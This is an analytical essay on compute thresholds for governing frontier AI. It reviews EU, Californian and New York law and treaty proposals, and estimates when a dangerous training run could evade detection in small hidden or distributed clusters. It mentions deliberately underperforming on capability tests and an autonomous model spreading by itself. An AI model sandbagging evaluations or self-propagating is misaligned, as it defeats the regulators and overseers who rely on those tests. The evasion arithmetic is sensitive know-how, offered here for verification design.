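A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 27 times the usual inference compute to perform like one trained with 10²⁶, and a model trained with 10²⁴ would need about 720 times. Both figures depend on a rough estimate of the exponent relating training compute to inference compute. Studies put it between 0.5 and 1, so the first figure could be anywhere from 10 to 100.

The rule also fails once extra inference stops helping, as happens with many methods. Ord notes, however, that researchers were quickly finding ways to overcome these plateaus. OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. Longer reasoning helps most with tasks that take people a long time and with problems that have checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming. It also makes every answer more expensive. A company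 serving millions of customers can't multiply all its inference by 1,000, but a group that needs only a few very good answers might be able to.

None of the regimes reviewed in *Beyond Training* (2026) attaches any duty to inference. The paper cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos that lists four ways to get frontier capabilities while staying below a training threshold. A developer can use inference heavily, fine-tune a smaller pretrained model, reuse parts of existing models, or expand a model it already has.

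One could instead count training and inference together. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes a weighted sum of their logarithms,

index = w₁ × log(training compute) + w₂ × log(inference compute)

which has the same form as Ord's rule. The trouble is that training compute is fixed once training ends, while inference compute depends on the user and the task. The same weights could be legal on one customer's budget and illegal on another's. Ord describes this as a change from regulating dangerous objects to regulating dangerous uses. Inspectors would need to know how much computation went into each task, in data centres that handle enormous numbers of them.

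Ord also considers a compromise with two thresholds. A regime could cover every model above 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining, plus any model above about 10²⁴ FLOP whose post-training lets it benefit from long reasoning. This is more workable because inspectors can tell whether a model is covered before anyone uses it. But developers now train most leading models to reason at length, so in practice the lower threshold would determine whether most of them are covered.

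### Thresholds in law

The European Union has the lowest general threshold in force. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against attack. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and it will not apply in full until 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

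A developer may rebut the presumption by showing that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. The Commission may also classify a model below the threshold as risky, using criteria such as the quality of its data, the number of its parameters and how many people use it.

California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish the frameworks they use to manage severe risks. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days under California's law and within 72 hours under New York's. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, used a training cost of $100 million as a test, but the governor vetoed it, as *The California Report on Frontier AI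 Policy* (2025) recounts.

The figure of 10²⁶ comes from Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, which required companies to tell the US government about training runs above that size and to share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The 10²⁶ threshold is now high enough to miss important models, including most of Anthropic's 2026 releases. If Anthropic has trained even one model above the threshold, it must still meet the duties placed on developers, but duties tied to a particular model don't apply to its smaller models.

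### Thresholds in treaty proposals

Unlike the laws, most treaty proposals would ban training above some limit. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains draft text for such a ban. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" that would stop large runs through controls on chips. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the figures from that proposal and three others from 2025: a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

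| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | Licence, regulation or monitoring above (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 draft | 10²⁴ | 10²¹ |
| Scher and colleagues, draft treaty | 10²⁴, or 10²³ of post-training | 10²² |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | None given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ |

The thresholds in the strictest and loosest bans differ by a factor of 1,000. If the compute needed for a capability falls sixfold a year, that difference equals a little under four years of progress.

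Some proposals also deal with what a training count misses. The draft by Scher and colleagues caps post-training separately, so a developer can't improve an existing model without limit. *A Narrow Path* would require a licence for any change that makes a model more capable, however much compute it took. It would also ban computing clusters faster than 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, roughly 10,000 H100s at full speed. Aguirre's limit is ten times higher. A speed limit applies to both training and inference, so inspectors don't need to tell them apart, but it also restricts companies that only want to serve many customers.

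### Whether a fixed threshold can work

No government has explained why it set its threshold at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. Hooker, a computer scientist, makes this one of the main complaints in an essay arguing that fixed thresholds are likely to fail.

She argues that the relationship between compute and risk changes too quickly for a fixed threshold. Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score for a model with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years. These comparisons are a little loose because they use parameters rather than compute, and a small model can take a lot of compute to train if it trains on enough text. But they are consistent with the estimates of algorithmic progress.

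Hooker also doubts that anyone can say how much compute a dangerous ability requires. Scaling laws predict pretraining loss, and even those predictions often rest on fewer than 100 models. Particular abilities are much harder to predict. Code generation has improved fairly smoothly with compute, while other abilities have improved erratically. Regulators therefore have little evidence for setting a threshold just below the point where models become dangerous.

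Hooker's remaining objection is that the rules leave unclear what to count. For mixture-of-experts models, they don't specify whether to count the training of all the parts or only the active ones. She would count them all. The rules also don't specify how to treat a product that combines several models, each below the limit. The biological threshold in the US order had a gap that developers could exploit. A developer could keep biological sequences to just under half of the training data and face only the general limit, which was 1,000 times higher. Yet one model exceeded the biological threshold sixfold without seeming much more dangerous than its predecessors.

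Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each link is imperfect. Still, they think Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for. In their view, a threshold should be a first filter that picks out the few models that deserve a closer look. Tests of those models then determine what the developer has to do. Compute suits this purpose because a developer can estimate it before training starts, an outsider can check it without seeing trade secrets, and small companies use too little of it to be affected. Capability tests can't replace it as a filter because they can't be run until a model exists.

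This answers some of Hooker's objections well. If a harmless model is above the threshold, the tests will show that it is harmless and the developer can drop the extra precautions. It works much less well when a dangerous model is below the threshold, because then nobody tests it. Better algorithms and longer reasoning both cause this kind of error. The EU partly addresses it by letting the Commission classify smaller models, provided that somebody brings them to its attention.

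The argument gives even less support to a treaty that bans training above a limit. Such a treaty has no second stage, so the threshold alone determines what is allowed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) advises against this, on the grounds that compute is too poor a proxy to determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. Heim and Koessler likewise say that compute should generally not determine which safety measures a developer must take.

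Supporters of a ban justify compute limits differently. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that tests can only find the dangers that testers think to look for, and that they may come too late if the model is uncontrollable. A compute limit takes effect before anyone has built the system. If one believes that the next generation of models might be catastrophic, stopping some harmless runs is acceptable. But the argument only works if the limit is low enough to stop the dangerous runs, and the level needed to do that keeps falling.

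### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two things that happen when training becomes more efficient. They write a model's performance p as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends, f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a.

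The money needed to reach a given level of performance falls over time, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance developers can get from a given budget also rises, which they call the performance effect. Both effects benefit all developers, including those already ahead.

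Suppose three developers each train one model a year, using 10²⁶, 10²⁵ and 10²⁴ FLOP respectively. A dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods, and the compute needed falls sixfold a year. The largest developer's model has the ability now. The middle developer can reach it after about 15 months and the smallest after about 31. By then the largest developer, still using 10²⁶ FLOP, has a model that would have taken 10²⁸ FLOP with today's methods.

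If the threshold is set at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, inspectors examine the most capable of the three developers' models every year. They never examine a model from the other two developers, even though after 31 months both can have the ability that originally worried the drafters.

Watching the frontier still has some value. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest developers to discover most dangerous abilities first, which gives everybody else time to prepare. A leading company could, for example, use its best model to find and repair software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. The extra time may help less in biology, where a defence can be much harder to make than a weapon.

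How long the interval lasts depends on things the simple model leaves out. Leading companies keep many of their methods secret, which slows the others down. But if a company publishes its model's weights, or a thief steals them, the interval ends at once. The leaders' advantage can also shrink once a model does a task about as well as anyone needs, because further progress adds little and the followers catch up.

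The example also assumes that the leader's newest models take more compute than the threshold, which is no longer certain.

Drafters have to decide what the threshold should track, because that determines whether it should rise or fall over time. The AI Act is aimed at models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available, so a threshold that follows this definition rises as training runs grow. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, likewise expects the 10²⁶ standard to rise so that it affects only a few systems. Under Miotti's draft treaty, by contrast, the limits are expected to fall, because their purpose is to keep a given level of capability out of reach. A regime with both aims needs two thresholds, one tied to the most advanced models and another tied to dangerous capabilities.

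### Ways of revising the line

The simplest way to keep the limit tied to a fixed capability is to write a schedule into the agreement that lowers the limit each year by the expected gain in efficiency. Everyone then knows the future limits in advance, and nobody has to renegotiate. But the drafters must guess the gain, and published estimates range from a factor of about 3 to about 60 per year. Suppose the limit starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and the drafters assume a factor of 3. After two years the limit is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the true factor was 10, the capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP now takes 10²⁴, so the limit is 11 times too high. If the drafters overestimate the gain, the limit falls too fast and starts to ban harmless work.

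Heim and Koessler add that algorithmic progress only gives the fastest rate at which the threshold might need to fall. Society may become better at coping with a given capability, or evidence may show that models of some size are harmless. In either case, a threshold lowered on a schedule would keep falling for no good reason.

Most proposals rely on periodic review. Miotti's proposed treaty requires a conference of its parties at least once a year, and Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a panel of experts. The AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold without a new law, though Ansari notes that there is no formula for doing so. He cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10²⁶. Reviewers can weigh evidence that a formula leaves out, but they can also give in to lobbying. In a treaty, a country whose companies would lose from a lower limit has a strong reason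 to delay the change.

A limit also goes out of date between reviews. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year and reviews happen every T years, a limit that was right on the first day is too high by a factor of g^T on the last. With yearly reviews and a factor of 16, the panel would have to set the limit 16 times too low at the start for it to stay safe all year. Heim and Koessler recommend an examination at least every couple of months, which would reduce the necessary margin to about 1.6. That schedule is feasible for a regulator with its own staff, but much less so for a conference of governments.

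A panel also needs evidence, and the most direct kind comes from testing models just below the compute limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a broad set of capability tests. When a model reaches a given score with less compute than any earlier model, the panel would lower the limit. For instance, if a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP matches one that took 10²⁵, the panel would halve the limit.

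Testing models lets regulators correct the threshold by observation rather than forecast, but only after somebody has built a model to test. Regulators would also need access to models that the threshold exempts, so developers some way below it would have to cooperate. A developer who wants the threshold to stay high could deliberately make a model do badly on the tests. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that the tests are imprecise and want a substantial safety margin.

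Hooker suggests a relative threshold that would need no revision. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures, including compute, and examine roughly the top 5 to 10 percent. The EU defines the risk of poverty in a similar way, as an income below 60 percent of the median. A relative threshold would give regulators a predictable amount of work and guarantee that they examine some current models. However, it would select models by how they compare with each other, regardless of how dangerous they are. If half of all models could help someone make a pathogen, regulators would still examine only the top tenth. Developers could also dilute the ranking by releasing many weak models, unless the rules specified which models to include.

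### Who comes under a lower line

Under each method, the threshold can be lowered to keep up with better algorithms, but a lower threshold covers more people. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the computation for a 10²⁶ FLOP run cost about $70 million, and about $7 million for a 10²⁵ FLOP run. They assumed a low rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100 and left out the cost of staff and experiments. They also cite a finding that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years.

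The table applies these figures to a regime that tries to keep one capability out of reach. The regime's threshold starts at 10²⁶ FLOP, and the compute needed to reach the capability falls by a factor of six each year.

| Years after the start | Threshold needed (FLOP) | Cost of a run at the threshold, constant chip prices | Cost with cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | $70 million | $70 million |
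| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | $12 million | $8 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | $1.9 million | $1 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | $320,000 | $120,000 |

At the start, the regime covers a few very rich companies. Two years later it covers any start-up or university department that can raise a million dollars, and after three years the cost is within reach of some individuals. Most of them have no interest in dangerous abilities, but inspectors would have to check them all to find the few who do.

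A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that by the end of 2028 there would be 81 models above 10²⁶ FLOP and 165 above 10²⁵, so lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would roughly double the number of models to oversee. The forecast counts models rather than developers, and one company may release several. It doesn't extend to 10²⁴ or below, where many of the treaty proposals would set their thresholds and where far more organisations can afford to train models.

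The growing number of developers who cross the threshold is one reason to raise it, even when better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler point out that raising it to spare small developers means accepting more risk. California and New York instead use revenue tests to excuse smaller companies from the heaviest duties. That makes sense for a law about the conduct of large businesses, but it would be a poor model for a treaty against a particular capability, because the access effect brings that capability to small developers next, and a revenue test would exempt them.

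Several treaty proposals instead add a lower threshold with lighter duties. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP remain legal, but the developer must accept monitoring. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of 10²² FLOP costs about $7,000. A verifier can't expect everyone with that much money to declare their runs, so it would have to find the undeclared ones.

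## Working out when a dangerous training run could fit in a hidden cluster

Lowering a threshold only helps if verifiers can find the places where somebody might break it. If a dangerous model takes so little compute that a developer can train it in what looks like an ordinary small office block, the parties can still agree to a lower limit, but they can't enforce it on a developer who has declared nothing. As algorithms improve, the parties to a compute-only regime therefore have to keep lowering the limit, and eventually they can't enforce the limit they need.

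Enforcement starts to fail when a dangerous training run fits in a cluster below the detection limit, which is the size of the smallest undeclared computing facility that verifiers can expect to find. A designer can estimate when that will happen from the size of the run, the speed of the chips and the yearly gain in efficiency.

### Why the search for hidden chips fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: controlling the chips that verifiers know about, tracking new chips as they leave the factory, and finding hidden chips. They then ask how each task changes as the compute needed for a violation shrinks.

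Controlling known chips gets more expensive, because more people become able to break the agreement, but not much harder technically. Inspectors monitor every chip individually, so a small forbidden run is no more likely to escape detection than a large one. If they stop trusting their instruments, they can cut the power to the whole site. This assumes the agreement covers only specialised AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether consumer graphics cards could also be used to violate it.

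Tracking new chips also remains effective. Nobody can build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because the process is too complex and the plant too big. If the threshold fell far enough, less advanced chips might be enough, and a secret factory would become conceivable. But it would still be larger and easier to spot than the clusters verifiers would have to find at the same threshold.

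Verifiers searching for hidden chips have no declared site or serial number to start from. Smaller facilities are harder to find because they employ fewer people, draw less power and resemble a larger number of ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first verification task to become intractable, and that the whole regime depends on it, because without it inspectors monitor only the compute that the parties choose to show them.

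Tracking new chips can keep the hidden stock from growing, but that stock becomes more useful as training methods improve. A thousand hidden chips that are too few to train anything dangerous in the first year may be enough by the third, even if their owner never adds another.

### How small a facility verifiers can find

Koopmanschap and Barten put the detection limit at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts. Verifiers should find most unconcealed facilities above that size, mainly by satellite, but their chances drop sharply below it.

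The main clue in a satellite image is the cooling equipment. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machines. Cooling towers beside a small building are unusual, since only 3 percent of American commercial buildings with up to 18,500 square metres of floor space have one, compared with 43 percent of larger buildings. Smaller facilities use more common types of cooling equipment.

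| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Known data centres at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Common air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The counts in the last column are worldwide estimates, and they show how much work the search would involve. Inspectors could visit 1,325 sites in a year or two. Visiting 30,000 would be much harder. At 0.1 megawatts, they would also have to consider the millions of ordinary businesses that use as much electricity.

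The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin and comes from one open-source analysis, in which a program by Joshua Clymer searched satellite images for data centres. The program recognised every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. But the largest of those four drew only 3.2 megawatts, so the program wasn't tested on facilities between 3.2 and 10. How often such a program mistakes ordinary buildings for data centres also matters, because inspectors would have to check each one. Koopmanschap and Barten stress that their figure shows what is possible at 10 megawatts and doesn't prove that smaller facilities are undetectable. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

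People who search public records for data centres miss even large ones. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that many sites below 100 megawatts never appear in news reports or databases, and could add up to a significant amount of compute. Satellite images are most reliable once somebody knows where to look. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two very large sites, in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates, with what the companies had announced, and reports that the work on the ground did not always match.

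If a government deliberately hides a facility, the search is harder still, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They estimate that about a million of the chips produced so far have no traceable owner, which sets a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster.

Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, about a third of the country's AI compute. These chips may well be in large, visible data centres, but Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that they lack the sales records investigators would otherwise follow. Barnett works at MIRI, the institute behind one of the strictest draft treaties.

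A cluster at the detection limit amounts to about one part in 2,000 of the AI compute sold by the end of 2025, going by the total in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). An inventory that accounted for 99.9 percent of all chips would still miss enough chips for two such clusters. The inventory also gets harder the longer governments wait, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

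Verifiers might lower the detection limit by combining sources of information. Baker and colleagues suggest asking the suppliers of the other specialised equipment that data centres need besides chips. They also suggest comparing declared data centres with their building plans, as nuclear inspectors do with nuclear facilities, to check that there are no extra rooms for undeclared chips. Nobody has yet shown how far such measures would lower the limit.

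### How much a cluster can compute

The amount of computation a cluster performs is

C = N × s × u × T

where N is the number of chips, s the peak speed of each in FLOP per second, u the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice, and T the length of the run in seconds. Take chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, slightly more than an H100, and let them run at 40 percent of it for one year, or 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds. Each chip then performs about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

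A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore take about 7,900 of these chips, slightly below the detection limit. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less compute than that, so on these assumptions a patient developer with the company's methods and data could train a similar model in a facility that verifiers might not find.

A developer who wants to finish sooner is easier to catch, because completing the same run in 100 days takes about 29,000 chips, well above the limit. But if the compute needed falls sixfold a year, the 100-day run will fit on 10,000 chips after about seven months.

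### The time remaining

With a yearly gain of g, it takes ln(C₀ / C) / ln g years before a capability that needs C₀ FLOP today fits on a cluster that can perform C FLOP. The following table gives this time for a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today. The smallest cluster has 16 chips, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unregistered.

| Chips | FLOP in one year | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 | g = 60 |
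|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | Fits now | Fits now | Fits now | Fits now |
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 years | 1.2 years | 0.7 years | 0.5 years |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.0 years | 2.4 years | 1.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 16 | 2 × 10²³ | 5.7 years | 3.5 years | 2.2 years | 1.5 years |

For a capability that some model already has, the evidence on catch-up supports using the column for 16. Compared with a regime that could find only clusters of 10,000 chips, one that could find every cluster of 1,000 chips would gain less than a year, and one that could find every cluster of more than 16 chips would gain a little over two years.

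These are the dates when a run could start. The model would be ready a year later.

Changing an assumption by a factor of k moves the date by ln k / ln g years, so even quite large errors move it by months rather than decades.

| Change in the assumptions | Effect on the date at g = 6 | At g = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| The capability needs 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP today | 7 months later | 5 months later |
| It needs only 10²⁵ FLOP today | 15 months earlier | 10 months earlier |
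| The chips run at 30 percent of peak speed | 2 months later | 1 month later |
| Lower-precision arithmetic doubles their speed | 5 months earlier | 3 months earlier |
| The developer needs half the chips for experiments | 5 months later | 3 months later |
| The run lasts 100 days instead of a year | 9 months later | 6 months later |

The starting compute requirement is the assumption most open to dispute. In the forum discussion of Anthropic's figures, backslashN argued that they were bad news for agreements that rely on watching compute. For example, the Plan A proposal would let researchers publish better algorithms because governments would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that Anthropic's next very large model will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If a danger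 first appears at that size, the training run will fit on 16 chips after about five years if the yearly gain is 6-fold, or a little over three years if it is 16-fold. But Kaplan writes that many of the 2026 models used considerably less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so runs that match their capabilities would fit sooner than the first table suggests.

When algorithms improve quickly, a developer with a very small cluster does better to wait for better methods than to train for many years. If the developer has to choose a method at the start and keep it, a run that lasts L years and ends on a given date has effective compute proportional to L × g^(−L), where g is the yearly gain from algorithmic progress. This is greatest when L = 1 / ln g, which is about 11 months at a gain of 3 and four months at a gain of 16. At a gain of 16, a developer who waits an extra six months and then trains for 100 days finishes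 about three months ahead of one who trains for a full year. The one-year run assumed in the table is therefore already generous to the cheater.

The formula leaves out memory, which could make small clusters less useful than their speed suggests. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. According to Barnett, the weights of the leading open models take up about 1,000 gigabytes, and training needs room for several more numbers per weight. A developer with 16 chips would have to train a much smaller model or accept a large loss of speed. Some gains from better methods also shrink in small runs, so g should fall as the run gets smaller. An agreement that stopped large training runs might also slow research generally. These effects make the dates for 16 chips less certain than those for 1,000.

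Better hardware, however, makes compute easier to hide. Satellites and electricity records reveal heat and power, and each new generation of chips does more computation per watt. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 0.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity for 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, and 1.9 gigawatts for 1.7 million two years later. At those ratios, a 10-megawatt facility could hold about 5,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 and 9,000 in 2025, so a fixed power limit would allow about a third more compute each year. This matters less once an agreement is in force, as long as new chips can't reach hidden sites.

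Even if verifiers correctly predict when a hidden cluster could train a dangerous model, they won't know when such a model could spread, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. If anyone trains a dangerous model and the weights leak, verifiers have to worry about every cluster able to run it, and those clusters may be far below any detection limit from the start.

### Training spread over many small sites

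The calculation so far assumes that the whole run takes place in one facility. A developer might instead link many clusters over the internet, each too small to require registration.

Communication between sites used to be the obstacle. In the usual method, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites combine their results after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way would take 5,000 years over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second. But researchers have found that sites can work alone for as many as 500 steps before they exchange results, with only a small loss of quality. They can also compress what they send. Epoch AI concludes that training a frontier-sized model over the internet is probably feasible.

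It is still less efficient than training in one place, and the loss grows with the number of sites. In experiments, going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs as much again, n sites need

1.5^(log₈ n)

times as much compute as a single data centre, or about 6 times as much for 10,000 sites. Nobody has tested this at such a scale.

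By the formula, the run in the earlier example would need about 500 sites of 16 chips to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a year if there were no loss. With the loss, it would need about 2,200 sites and 36,000 chips, more than four times as many chips as in a single facility. If the compute needed then falls sixfold a year, the number of sites drops to about 240 after one year and 26 after two. An operation with 2,200 sites would be very hard to keep secret, but one with 26 would be no bigger than a small chain of shops, and it would be possible a year and a half before the run fits on one 16-chip site.

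At the end of 2025, the largest models trained over the internet had used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1,000 times less than the largest models overall. Their training compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about five and a half years, though Epoch AI doubts that such projects can collect enough chips this decade. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, reached a speed that would allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.

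*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a larger run than its predecessors. Anyone with suitable hardware could help to train the model, which has 72 billion parameters and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Training took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. On standard tests, the model did about as well as models of similar size trained in ordinary data centres.

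That is 50 times the size at which MIRI's draft treaty would start to monitor training, but half the size at which it would ban training. But these projects recruit participants openly, so their growth is a poor guide to what a secret network could do. A secret network has to obtain its own chips and keep everyone who handles them quiet.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across scattered sites than pretraining, because each site can keep generating attempts at problems with a slightly outdated copy of the model. In 2025, the company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way, with more than 800 machines producing attempts. As developers put more of their compute into reinforcement learning, a larger part of a training run can be done at scattered sites.

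### Proposed responses to distributed training

MIRI's draft had already banned distributed training above its limits, but a ban doesn't help much if nobody can find the sites. An evader could collect thousands of chips in small clusters, each below the registration limit. If inspectors found one, its owner could claim it was unrelated to the others.

MIRI therefore added a memory limit in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). The revised rule requires registration for any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if the cluster falls below the limit on computing power. In the most common form of distributed training, each site has to hold a whole copy of the model, so the memory at each site limits the model's size. MIRI simulated such networks and found that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost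 of a secret frontier-scale run and forces the evader to use five times as many sites. It expects the evader would then need tens of thousands of sites.

This change is easy to make and affects few ordinary users, but how well it works depends on how distributed training develops. Some methods split the model across sites, so the limited memory at each site doesn't restrict the size of the whole model. Epoch AI describes an 8-billion-parameter model that the company Pluralis trained this way. MIRI's simulation includes a version of the technique, but the simulation extrapolates from published experiments to scales that nobody has tried. A more efficient method would make the limit less effective.

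Most other responses target the people and chips involved. MIRI relies on finding nearly all chips at the start, on rewards and protection for whistleblowers, and on inspections at short notice. A network of tens of thousands of sites needs technicians to visit them, and any technician could report it. Finding one site may also lead inspectors to the rest. Barnett adds that internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, though a competent adversary might evade detection. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) argues that export controls remain relevant, which makes sense because scattered training needs more chips than training in one place.

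Nearly all of these measures work better against large networks. When a run needs thousands of sites, someone will probably reveal it or an inspector will probably find a site by chance. Both are much less likely when the run needs only 26 sites, so governments would have to lower the limit for unregistered clusters and inspect far more people.

### Which losses governments could reverse

Barnett lists 15 developments that would take away governments' ability to restrain AI if they later decided to, and judges how easily governments could undo each one.

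| Could governments undo it? | Developments |
|---|---|
| Yes | Somebody defeats the monitoring of chips; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; states lack the will to enforce the rules |
| With difficulty | Existing chips spread beyond tracking; chip production spreads; distributed training improves; restrictions on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; geopolitical power shifts |
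| Almost impossible | Algorithms keep improving; a new approach needs far less training compute, or longer reasoning replaces it; somebody trains a dangerous model; its weights get out; an autonomous model spreads by itself |

Chips are physical objects, so even after they have spread, a determined government can buy them back, seize them or wait for them to wear out. Inspectors who find tampering can install better equipment, or switch the chips off in the meantime. A state that refuses inspections this year may accept them after a frightening accident.

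Governments have no such remedy for an efficient training method once researchers in several countries know it. Barnett describes the same difficulty with trained models. A developer makes many copies during training, each fits on an ordinary disk, and no one knows how to prove to a rival that the last copy is gone. A description of an algorithm is far smaller than a model and may exist only in someone's memory. If governments wait until a dangerous run fits on 1,000 chips, they can't raise the requirement back to 10,000.

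Algorithmic progress also makes some of the other losses worse. It reduces the number of sites a distributed run needs, and it can lead directly to a dangerous model. It does more damage if many chips have already escaped tracking. Barnett thinks compute-based governance would probably become infeasible at some point if progress continued unchecked, for instance if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

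These classifications are his judgements, and he gives no probabilities. Something "almost impossible to undo" is also not necessarily "fatal", because governments might respond to an efficient algorithm with better defences against what the resulting models can do, or with closer inspection of small clusters. But both would take time to develop, and the regime may have only a few years.

There is also no clear warning before control is lost. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many or, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do. Barnett therefore recommends acting early on measures that are easy to take now: recording where chips are, keeping chip production concentrated, steering small customers towards renting computing power instead of buying chips, and developing monitoring equipment. These measures reduce the number of chips available to a hidden cluster but don't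 change g, and he expects that a halt lasting more than a few months would also need some restrictions on research.

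## Judging whether limits on compute also slow algorithmic research

Supporters of compute-only verification can argue that limiting chips would also slow algorithmic research. Researchers find better methods by training models and comparing the results, and they do so on the same chips that inspectors watch. If an agreement limits those chips, researchers can run fewer experiments, so the yearly gain in efficiency, g, should fall and each threshold should last longer. This is the best defence of watching compute alone, because the regime would then slow the algorithmic progress that makes it obsolete. Forecasts of when a dangerous run will fit in a hidden cluster usually assume instead that algorithms keep improving at the same pace after an agreement takes effect.

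Whether the defence holds depends on how much compute researchers need to find a better method and how far extra research labour can make up for having fewer chips. AI systems now supply some of that labour, which weakens the defence.

### The compute behind past innovations

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to develop 36 pretraining innovations. Barnett took the innovations from Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and three earlier models in the same families, because these were among the best open models of their time and their developers described the training in detail. He left out methods that the developers didn't use, even famous ones.

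For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model in the original paper, including versions trained only to test the effect of removing a component. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips. The table gives five of his examples. The last column shows how long eight H100s would take to do the same work, each running at 40 percent of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

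| Innovation | Purpose | Total FLOP | Chip speed (trillion FLOP per second) | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
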